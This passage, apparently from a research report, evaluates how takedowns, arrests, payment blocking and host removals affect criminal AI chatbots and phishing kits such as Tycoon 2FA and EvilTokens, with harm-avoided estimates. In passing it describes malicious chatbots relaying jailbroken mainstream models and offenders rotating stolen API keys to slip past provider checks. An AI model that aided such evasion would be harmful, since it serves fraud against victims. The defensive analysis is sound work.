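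A reseller's server is also useful to watch. Okta found that the operator of Poison Claude could see every prompt its customers sent. A police force that gained lawful control of such a server could see the same prompts, as well as payment details that the AI company never receives. Hughes and colleagues likewise describe chatbots as a control point from which police could observe offenders, a risk that forum members have noticed. But to keep watching, police would have to leave the server running, which would continue to help its buyers commit crimes.

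### Hosts and sales channels

Criminal services often rely on ordinary hosting companies, which have the right to remove them but may not know they are there. In the *Malla* study, BadGPT used Cloudflare, and BLACKHATGPT's shop was on Netlify, a popular service for publishing websites. XXXGPT's demonstration stayed on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, although it clearly broke Poe's rules.

Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT about the malicious chatbots they had found there. Poe asked for the names, while FlowGPT did not reply. By March 2024, 30% of the chatbots on Poe had disappeared, compared with 14% on FlowGPT. If FlowGPT's figure is the normal rate at which such projects disappear, Poe removed about 20 chatbots that would otherwise have stayed up. But the two platforms may differ in other ways, and the researchers found no clear proof that their warning led to the removals. Most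 of the chatbots on both platforms stayed up even though the researchers had already identified them, because the hosts were unwilling to act.

A criminal service can lose its host without a defender having acted against it. EscapeGPT's vendor announced that the project was closing and gave no reason, so its website may have gone down because he stopped running it. A vendor who wants to continue can usually rent another server, as the attackers may have done after Huntress blocked the hosting company Railway.

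Acting against sales channels is even less effective. A forum or Telegram can delete an advertisement, but existing subscribers keep their access. Most of the vendor accounts in the *Malla* study were created after February 2023 and seemed to exist mainly to promote these services, so losing one would have done the vendor little harm. WormGPT's vendor had more to lose because his HackForums account dated from January 2021, and its history may have reassured buyers. With so many swindlers in the trade, a seller's reputation may be the hardest part of a sales channel to replace. Forum administrators can destroy it by labelling the seller a fraud, but they are not usually on the defenders' side.

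### Payment and the lesson of spam

The best-known evidence for a payment chokepoint comes from the trade in goods advertised by spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced every stage of the spam business, from the link in the email to the delivery of the product. They collected nearly a billion web addresses over three months in 2010 and focused on pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software.

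The researchers bought the goods to find out which banks were involved. They attempted 120 purchases, and 56 went through completely. A company that issued their payment cards helped them identify the bank that collected each payment for the seller. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. By the formula for the effective number of tools, this trade depended on the equivalent of at most about 3.3 banks.

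The argument rested on concentration and also on how hard it was to replace a bank. Domain names and servers were cheap, and a seller could replace them almost at once. Opening a new bank account to take card payments could require set-up fees and days or weeks of checks. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that banks that issued cards to Western customers refuse certain payments to the few banks that served spammers. This would not have required cooperation from the spammers' banks or the countries where those banks operated.

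Later events supported the idea. McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners and card networks began to act against such accounts (*Priceless*, 2012). The sellers lost accounts, and some could no longer take card payments. Others adapted, for example by screening customers more carefully to keep out investigators making test purchases.

Cryptocurrency removes much of this advantage. Someone with a Bitcoin address can receive money without a bank's permission and create another address in seconds. Lin and colleagues found criminal AI shops that used Sellix, a company that could close a seller's account, and BTCPay Server, free software that sellers can run on their own machines. No company can close a shop that uses BTCPay Server by refusing to process its payments. When their paper was accepted in June 2024, the shops for XXXGPT, WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still open, although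 WormGPT's creator had announced its closure ten months earlier.

Spammers sold to ordinary people, most of whom would pay only by card, so spammers who could no longer take cards lost most of their customers. Criminal AI services also differ in this respect, because they sell to offenders who may already hold cryptocurrency. Banning card payments for these services would inconvenience some beginners but would probably not deter people who already buy stolen passwords or malware.

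However, cryptocurrency makes payments easier to watch. The Bitcoin ledger is public, so Lin and colleagues could estimate WormGPT's income. It shows addresses, not names, but a vendor who wants ordinary money will often use an exchange that checks identities, and police can ask the exchange who owns the account. This is slower than closing a bank account and leads to one vendor at a time, but the record does not disappear while investigators work.

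Banks may still be a chokepoint when offenders collect their money. A buyer who tricks a company into paying a false invoice usually needs a bank account to receive the payment. Blocking these accounts would affect offenders whichever AI they use, and also those who use none. But the accounts may be spread across many banks and account holders, and nobody has shown that the buyers of criminal AI services depend on as few banks as the spammers did.

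### Where there is nothing central to act on

Some criminal tools have no shared point that a defender can remove. Meta, for example, could neither patch nor take back the open-weight version of Llama behind FreedomGPT.

Whether anyone can cut off an offender's access to a model depends on where the model runs, not on whether its files are public. EvilTokens used Llama models hosted by Groq, which could have closed the account. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe malware called LameHug that depends in the same way on a model hosted by Hugging Face. KawaiiGPT is free to download from GitHub, but it relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, and the companies behind those models can refuse its requests. Only a model on the offender's own machine, or on a rented server whose owner does not inspect it, is beyond this kind of control.

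Tools that buyers run themselves also leave less evidence with the vendor. Buyers of APEX AI install it on their own systems, according to a report by the Japanese technology site @IT (2026) on Trellix's survey of underground listings. Seizing the vendor's accounts and logs may therefore not reveal what buyers did with the tool. Police could still find out who had paid, but they would have to recover evidence of its use from each buyer's computer or from the victims.

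Requests from stolen accounts do pass through a company that could block them, but they look like those of a real customer. @IT warns that ordinary login checks may not distinguish a thief using a stolen session from the account's owner. In one of Anthropic's cases, a politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, which he rotated so that his requests blended in with those of the owners. In another, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

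The owner of a stolen key can sometimes recognize misuse that the AI company can't. A small business knows whether it meant to send thousands of requests overnight, and it can set a spending limit or cancel the key. But this protection depends on many separate customers noticing in time, because an offender who has collected keys from several of them can switch to another when one stops working.

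## What happens when a vendor is shut down

When the authorities close a kit, its buyers may switch to another, much as an offender who loses one stolen key can switch to the next. Removing a vendor reduces harm only if the service stays closed and its buyers do not find a substitute. If the service returns under its old name or a new one, which is called rebound, the effect of the takedown is shorter. If its buyers move to another service, which is called displacement, the effect is smaller.

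A simple estimate takes account of both. If V is the normal number of attacks a day, d is the share by which it drops, T is the number of days the drop lasts, and m is the share of the missing attacks that buyers carry out with other tools, then

harm avoided = V × d × T × (1 − m)

Suppose a kit's buyers send 1,000 phishing emails a day, and a takedown halves that for 30 days. The takedown prevents 15,000 emails if nobody moves elsewhere, but only 3,000 if the buyers send 80% of the missing emails through a rival kit. Someone who counted only the closed kit's emails would see the same drop in both cases. Dividing the number of emails prevented by V, here 1,000 a day, gives 15 days of normal activity in the first case and three in the second, which makes takedowns of different sizes comparable.

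### The seizure of Tycoon 2FA's domains

The best-documented recent takedown is of Tycoon 2FA, the relay kit with thousands of buyers. The kit made little use of AI, although its operators used generative AI to make the harmless-looking pages that unwanted visitors saw.

On 4 March 2026, Microsoft seized 330 domains under an order from a federal court in New York. They included the control panels that buyers used and the fake login pages. Europol coordinated the police operation, and authorities in Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom seized other infrastructure. Among the private partners, Resecurity helped Microsoft get access to the kit, Coinbase helped trace stolen money, and the Shadowserver Foundation helped notify more than 200 computer emergency teams.

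The vendor had used Cloudflare's network to hide and run the kit's pages. Cloudflare (2026) puts the total at 24,000 domains, far more than the 330, though some were not yet in use. Cloudflare banned thousands of domains and programs on its network and suspended the accounts behind them. Some domains were registered in countries that do not cooperate with takedown requests, so Cloudflare showed visitors a warning page. The warning works only while a site's traffic passes through Cloudflare.

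Microsoft named the kit's main developer, whom it believes to be in Pakistan, but neither it nor Europol announced an arrest.

*Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that after the takedown, the daily volume of Tycoon attacks on CrowdStrike's customers fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then recovered. At the kit's peak of 30 million emails a month, or about a million a day, a 75% drop for two days would prevent about 1.5 million emails, equal to a day and a half of normal activity. Microsoft links the kit to 96,000 victims over about 31 months, or roughly 100 a day. If victims fell in proportion to emails, the takedown spared about 150 people.

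The recovery was quick partly because the takedown had missed some of the equipment. Several of the domains in CrowdStrike's list had been registered in 2025 and were still hosting Tycoon pages after the seizure. Most of the newer internet addresses that CrowdStrike lists for the kit's logins to stolen accounts first appeared on 1 or 2 March, before the takedown. CrowdStrike infers from the newer addresses that the vendor bought replacements afterward, but the dates are better evidence that existing equipment survived. Either way, buyers soon had a working service. When a single sender delivered 1.5 million emails on 17 March, most of the phishing pages Microsoft traced belonged to Tycoon.

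### Microsoft's longer record

Microsoft's later counts show a much larger fall than in those first weeks, when the takedown seemed to have little effect. Emails linked to Tycoon declined by 15% in March and 22% in April, then by 74% in May, to 1.5 million. In June they fell to 1.2 million, 92% below the monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025.

However, part of that decline came before the takedown. Working backwards from the May figure gives about 8.7 million emails in February, already 42% below the late-2025 average. From February to June, the number fell 86%. The monthly totals are less certain than the percentages, since an earlier Microsoft chart puts February and March near 11 million, and the company may have revised its counts.

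The choice of measurements and baseline changes the estimate enormously:

| Evidence | Normal volume per month | Emails prevented | Days of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's two-day drop | 30 million (peak) | 1.5 million | 1.5 |
| CrowdStrike's two-day drop | 8.7 million (February 2026) | 0.5 million | 1.5 |
| Microsoft's counts, March to June | 8.7 million (February 2026) | 19 million | 66 |
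| Microsoft's counts, March to June | 15.1 million (late 2025) | 45 million | 90 |

None of these figures allows for displacement, and the last two assume that volume would otherwise have stayed level.

The two companies disagree less than the table suggests. CrowdStrike's report covers March, when Microsoft also found Tycoon still busy. It draws on few cases, at least 30 suspected incidents between 4 and 6 March, whereas Microsoft counted millions of emails over several months. They do conflict on how well the attacks worked. Microsoft reports that people who clicked in March were much less likely to reach a working page, but CrowdStrike saw no material decline in successful account takeovers. Both may be right about their own customers. Both also have a stake in the findings, since Microsoft was assessing its own operation and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks that continue.

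The largest fall came two months after the seizure, and this delay is harder to explain. The damage may have taken time to reach the buyers. Late in March, the vendor began moving from Cloudflare to a mix of other hosts, where its pages had less protection from security scanners. If more pages then failed, buyers might have let their subscriptions lapse over the following weeks.

Some buyers may also have stayed with Tycoon but disappeared from Microsoft's count. *6 Reasons Why Device Code Phishing is the Fastest-Growing Threat of 2026* (The Hacker News, 2026), which sets out Push Security's findings, reports that Tycoon added device-code phishing in May, the month of the 74% fall. Microsoft does not explain how it recognises Tycoon emails. If it relies on links to the relay pages, it could have missed buyers who switched to the new feature.

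A third is that phishing of this type was declining anyway. Microsoft's figures for phishing attacks that use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated scanners, allow a rough check. Microsoft counted 11.9 million of these attacks in March, 41% of them through Tycoon, and 2.2 million in June, 12% through Tycoon. Microsoft sometimes describes these percentages as shares of sites, so applying them to attacks is an approximation. On that basis, attacks through Tycoon fell from about 4.9 million to 0.26 million, or by 95%. All other attacks fell from about 7 million to 1.9 million, or by 72%, although nobody had seized the domains behind them.

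If Tycoon had declined at the same rate as the others, it would have had about 1.35 million CAPTCHA attacks in June, but it had only a fifth of that. By the same calculation, its QR-code phishing was about 35% lower than the general decline would explain. So something specific to Tycoon probably reduced its use for months. The takedown is the obvious explanation, but the 92% figure overstates its effect.

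### Where the buyers went

Microsoft found that no single service replaced Tycoon at a comparable scale. By June there was much less CAPTCHA phishing through other kits than in March, so those kits had not kept any large group of Tycoon's former customers. Microsoft also cites Tycoon's shrinking share of CAPTCHA and QR-code phishing as evidence that its customers did not move elsewhere in large numbers, but that share would also shrink if they moved to rivals.

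Rival kits may have gained somewhat at first. In March, the month of the takedown, they were used for 7 million CAPTCHA attacks, more than the February total of about 5.3 million for all kits, including Tycoon. Attacks through rival kits therefore grew by at least a third that month, before falling again.

Buyers could also have moved to another technique, as Okta suspected when it compared Tycoon's old campaigns with new device-code phishing. The security company Barracuda counted 7 million device-code attacks in four weeks, according to The Hacker News, while monthly Tycoon emails fell by about 7.5 million between February and June. These counts come from companies with different customers and counting methods, so their similar size is no evidence that the same people were responsible. Still, device-code phishing was large enough to have absorbed many of Tycoon's buyers. The first surge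 of EvilTokens cannot have come from the seizure, however, because it began two days earlier.

Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) suggests that Tycoon's popularity "likely stemmed from" the disruption of two competing kits, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. The timing fits Caffeine, which Microsoft disrupted in November 2024, but fits RaccoonO365 poorly. Tycoon had already reached its 62% share of blocked phishing by mid-2025, and Microsoft (2025) announced the seizure of RaccoonO365's 338 websites that September.

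RaccoonO365's closure may still have helped Tycoon keep its lead. Tycoon's share of QR-code campaigns peaked in November 2025, and its share of CAPTCHA phishing peaked in December. But its total volume fell sharply in December and January, which would be surprising if many RaccoonO365 customers were switching to it. Microsoft has published some of the messages between the two kits' operators, but these do not show how many customers switched.

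Researchers would have to follow individual buyers to measure displacement directly. The hundreds of EvilTokens customer accounts that Cloudflare found may now make this possible. If investigators could link those accounts to later ones through payments or reused code, they could count how many buyers later used another kit and estimate m from that count instead of guessing it.

### Whether arrests last longer than seizures

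CrowdStrike argues that seizures have historically not worked well when police could not also make arrests. A vendor who loses a server but keeps the code, the customer list and the money can rent another server, which is hard to do from custody. If the vendor is arrested, the people who remain may not know how to maintain the kit or may be afraid to try.

The four phishing takedowns differ in this respect:

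| Kit | What defenders seized or disabled | Arrests | Evidence of what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaccoonO365, September 2025 | 338 websites | In Nigeria, three months later | Possible gain for Tycoon, but poor fit in timing |
| Tycoon 2FA, March 2026 | 330 domains, plus thousands banned by Cloudflare | None announced | Recovery within days, then a large decline by May |
| Kratos, July 2026 | 200 servers | Alleged developer, in Indonesia | No measurement of buyers' later activity |
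| EvilTokens, September 2026 | 50 websites and more than 150 other domains | Two alleged operators, in Britain | Same technique still in use with other tools |

The RaccoonO365 operation also began as a seizure. Cloudflare removed hundreds of domains and accounts in early September 2025, and Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* dates the arrests to December. Microsoft has since described the developer as arrested. Anyone still free had three months to rebuild or sell the code.

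In the Kratos case, police acted against the equipment and the alleged developer together. Help Net Security's *Police dismantle Kratos phishing platform behind 15,000 monthly campaigns* reports that seizing the servers shut the service down, and that the operator had earned at least €300,000 in subscriptions since 2024. That averages about €167 for each of the 1,800 buyers. Buyers who had paid so little would lose little by starting again with a competitor, if they could find one that trusted them.

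The EvilTokens case began when Microsoft made a report to London's Metropolitan Police in August, according to Greig. Officers arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on 11 September and released both on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft believes other people may have supported the service. Cloudflare blocked hundreds of domains and again used warning pages for sites that nobody could legally seize.

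Less than three months have passed since then, and the evidence so far is about the technique rather than the vendor's former customers. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) describes a device-code campaign that Huntress found in November. The attackers registered 468 devices of their own in the victims' Microsoft systems, which let them keep their access even after a password change. Huntress has not tied the campaign to any known group, and nothing links it to EvilTokens, so it cannot show that EvilTokens came back or that its buyers regrouped. But the campaign reached almost as many organisations as the 344 that Huntress counted in the EvilTokens surge of March, so shutting down the kit plainly did not end this type of attack.

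An exploit kit is rented software that attacks flaws in a visitor's browser to install malware. Blackhole, the leading exploit kit of its time, declined after Russian police arrested its author, known as Paunch, in October 2013. The kit needed regular updates to exploit new flaws, and these stopped after his arrest. Its customers moved to other kits or went back to sending malware as email attachments.

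Angler, a later market leader, disappeared in June 2016, days after Russia announced about 50 arrests over Lurk, a program for stealing from bank accounts. Kaspersky researchers later reported that the Lurk gang had also run Angler. Many of Angler's customers moved to a competitor called Neutrino, which reportedly doubled its price. The increase suggests that they badly needed a replacement and had few good options. Exploit kits faded over the following years, but browsers were also abandoning Flash, the plug-in whose flaws the kits had relied on most. In both cases, the arrests kept the vendor from recovering, but customers still moved to competitors.

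Publicity alone can occasionally close a service, as it did with the original WormGPT, but other people then took over the name. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech reports thousands of users for two such clones but gives no source. The one WormGPT service whose accounts researchers examined had about 200 paying subscribers.

Arrests appear more effective than seizures in these cases, but the comparison is not a fair one. Police can arrest a vendor only where the local authorities cooperate, and vendors in those countries may differ from the rest in skill or caution. Arrests also tend to accompany larger seizures, so it is difficult to tell which of the two had the effect. An arrest also doesn't remove the code, which others may copy. Cloudflare notes that Tycoon is widely believed to be a modified copy of an earlier kit, Dadsec.

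### The evidence from rented denial-of-service attacks

Stronger evidence comes from studies of booters, another rented criminal service. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. These attacks flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. The studies do not involve AI, but they are useful here because police have closed many booters on known dates, and researchers can count attacks across the whole market, including those by customers who switched booters.

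*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of records from sensors that posed as the badly configured servers attackers use to amplify their traffic, along with the attack totals that booters publish about themselves. The researchers used a regression model to estimate the number of attacks expected each week from the long-term trend and the season, and tested whether the actual number fell below the estimate after each police action.

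Closing a single booter led to a significant but short drop in attacks, while well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Broader actions had longer-lasting effects. In October 2016 HackForums, the forum where WormGPT later went on sale, closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks worldwide stayed down for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites and prosecutors charged three people. Attacks then fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, a reduction equal to 23 days of attacks at the normal rate.

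The study's most carefully controlled result concerns an advertising campaign rather than a closure. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people that using booters was illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise. A seasonal change or a new attack method should have affected both countries, so the difference is reasonable evidence that the warnings discouraged buyers.

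*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied a larger international operation that seized booter websites in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. It used several sets of attack records, web traffic data (including visits to the seized sites), and conversations on forums and Telegram. Over half of the booters seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, and all of those seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two days.

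Most of the returning booters, however, received 80% to 90% fewer visitors at their new domains than at their old ones, even though the sites looked almost the same. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but no effect lasted longer than about six weeks. If the reduction had held at full strength for all six weeks, it would have prevented as many attacks as normally occur in eight to 17 days. The second wave had little measurable effect on attacks, although some operators left the market and users talked more about the risk of getting caught.

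A vendor can be back online within a day and still have lost most of its customers, which may be part of what happened to Tycoon. Researchers who check only whether the site works will therefore overestimate the rebound. Relying on the vendor's traffic alone would lead them to overestimate the harm avoided, because in Vu and colleagues' data, attacks across the whole market fell far less than visits to the reopened sites.

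The numbers may not apply to phishing kits. Many booter customers are teenagers attacking people they know from online games, and a warning might make them stop. Someone who earns a living from false invoices has more reason to look for another supplier. But switching may also be harder for phishing kit customers, who may have to find a trusted contact and learn another control panel, while a booter customer needs only a new website.

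When a criminal chatbot is shut down, displacement is likely to be nearly complete. If 95% of its users can get the same text from a jailbroken mainstream model or a free open-weight one, m is 0.95, and even a permanent closure prevents only 5% of the activity it supported. No controlled study has tested this. A phishing kit with a working relay, or one that searches stolen inboxes on its own servers, is harder to replace, so closing it should prevent a larger share of its users' activity.

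### Closing a service or watching it

Police who gain access to a vendor's server can shut it down at once or leave it running to find out who the buyers are. Dutch police did the second with Hansa, an online market for drugs and other illegal goods, which they secretly took over in June 2017 and ran for about a month. In July, American authorities closed AlphaBay, a larger market. Takedowns normally achieve less when customers move to another market, but many AlphaBay customers moved to Hansa, which gave the police more suspects because they were recording buyers' messages and delivery addresses there.

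If police watch a vendor instead of closing it, they allow the harm that closure would have prevented in the meantime. This harm is smallest when closure would have little lasting effect. In the earlier example, 1,000 buyers commit 100 frauds a month. If closure would be permanent and nobody would move to another tool, a month of watching allows 100 frauds that closure would have prevented. If fraud would fall by 75% for only two days before the vendor returned to full strength, closure would prevent about five frauds, and police could prevent the same number by closing the vendor a month later.

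The gain depends on which buyers the police identify. Fifty average buyers commit five frauds a month between them, so arresting them would make up for 100 frauds in 20 months. Fifty of the skilled buyers from the earlier example commit 25 a month, so arresting them would do so in four months. A list of customers ranked by damage is therefore more useful than a long one, and a vendor's control panel is a good source for it because it tracks each buyer's victims.

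Police may still be able to identify a vendor's buyers after shutting it down, because seized servers and devices can contain months of customer records. When the Metropolitan Police and its partners closed the phishing service LabHost in April 2024, they also sent personal messages to hundreds of its users to show that the police knew who they were. The booter research gives some reason to think that such messages help, though nobody has measured their effect on phishing. Records are less useful if the vendor kept few of them, or if buyers used false names and payment methods that are hard to trace.

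Continued access also lets police warn victims before they lose money. But each warning may alert the offenders, and if police withhold one to protect the investigation, somebody may lose money as a result. This objection is weaker for a chatbot that mostly answers questions than for a kit that breaks into accounts every day. A private company such as Microsoft is in a different position from the police because its customers expect it to block an attack as soon as it sees one.

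### How pressure may scatter the market

Repeated takedowns may also change the kind of vendor that survives. Microsoft disrupted several phishing and account-theft services in the 18 months before it acted against Tycoon. It reports that many operators responded by restricting access, moving to closed channels or shutting down. Microsoft presents this as progress. A vendor that admits only trusted customers will probably sell less, but it will also be harder to find. Tycoon, for example, refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators.

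Some buyers had stopped depending entirely on EvilTokens before it closed. In Help Net Security's *The ARToken phishing panel targets Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026), Michael Kelley of Cisco Talos says that ARToken, the related control panel, looked most like an affiliate's customised version. An affiliate who runs a separate copy might keep working after the original vendor's arrest, provided the copy does not rely on the vendor's servers. Researchers first saw the control panel of MadApe, another device-code kit, on 19 August 2026, three weeks before the arrests, according to Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (2026). MadApe was therefore not a response to the arrests, but it was available to anyone looking for a replacement.

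Pressure is only one cause of this dispersal, and may not be the main one. By July, while EvilTokens was still operating, Push Security was tracking more than 25 device-code kits. It attributes the growth largely to AI-assisted programming. A new relay kit used to appear only once every few months, but vendors can now have a model write much of the code. Microsoft's investigators found that EvilTokens was itself largely vibe-coded. If AI makes building a kit less work, vendors can also replace a seized one sooner, which shortens T in the estimate of harm avoided and gives displaced buyers more places to go.

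Each takedown then affects fewer offenders. Removing one of 25 equally popular kits affects 4% of them, whereas removing a vendor with 62% of the market affects most of them, at least for a while. The EvilTokens case was the 40th court-authorised disruption by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit since 2008, a rate of about two a year. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes an attempt to speed this up by tracking how criminals rebuild after a takedown and using the findings in a programme to remove malicious domains faster.

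A scattered market has some advantages for defenders. Many small kits are less likely to fail or improve together, so the harm they cause should vary less from month to month, and no one vendor can pool as much stolen data. Small vendors may also offer worse support and less reliable software. But this doesn't guarantee less harm on average, and 25 kits could easily do more harm than one, even if that harm is steadier.

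Scattered vendors may still share suppliers. Group-IB traced 155 domains to MadApe and found that one registrar, Dynadot, handled 86% of the registrations it analysed. Many of the domains were created in batches, in the same second. A registrar that looked for such batches could interfere with a kit without knowing its name or finding its author.

Even when offenders run a free tool themselves, it can leave a shared trace that defenders can detect. The attackers in the November campaign appear to have registered their devices with ROADtools, an open-source toolkit that security testers also use. It has no criminal vendor to arrest or subscriptions to cancel. Blocking internet addresses would have stopped only part of the campaign. The attackers used five data-centre addresses to target accounts at 337 organisations with scripted logins, but they sent other logins through home broadband addresses,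 none of which they used against more than two victims. Yet all 468 devices reported the same Windows build, from a release that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2021, because that is the toolkit's default setting. Huntress now advises administrators to search their logs for that build. An attacker could presumably change the setting quickly.
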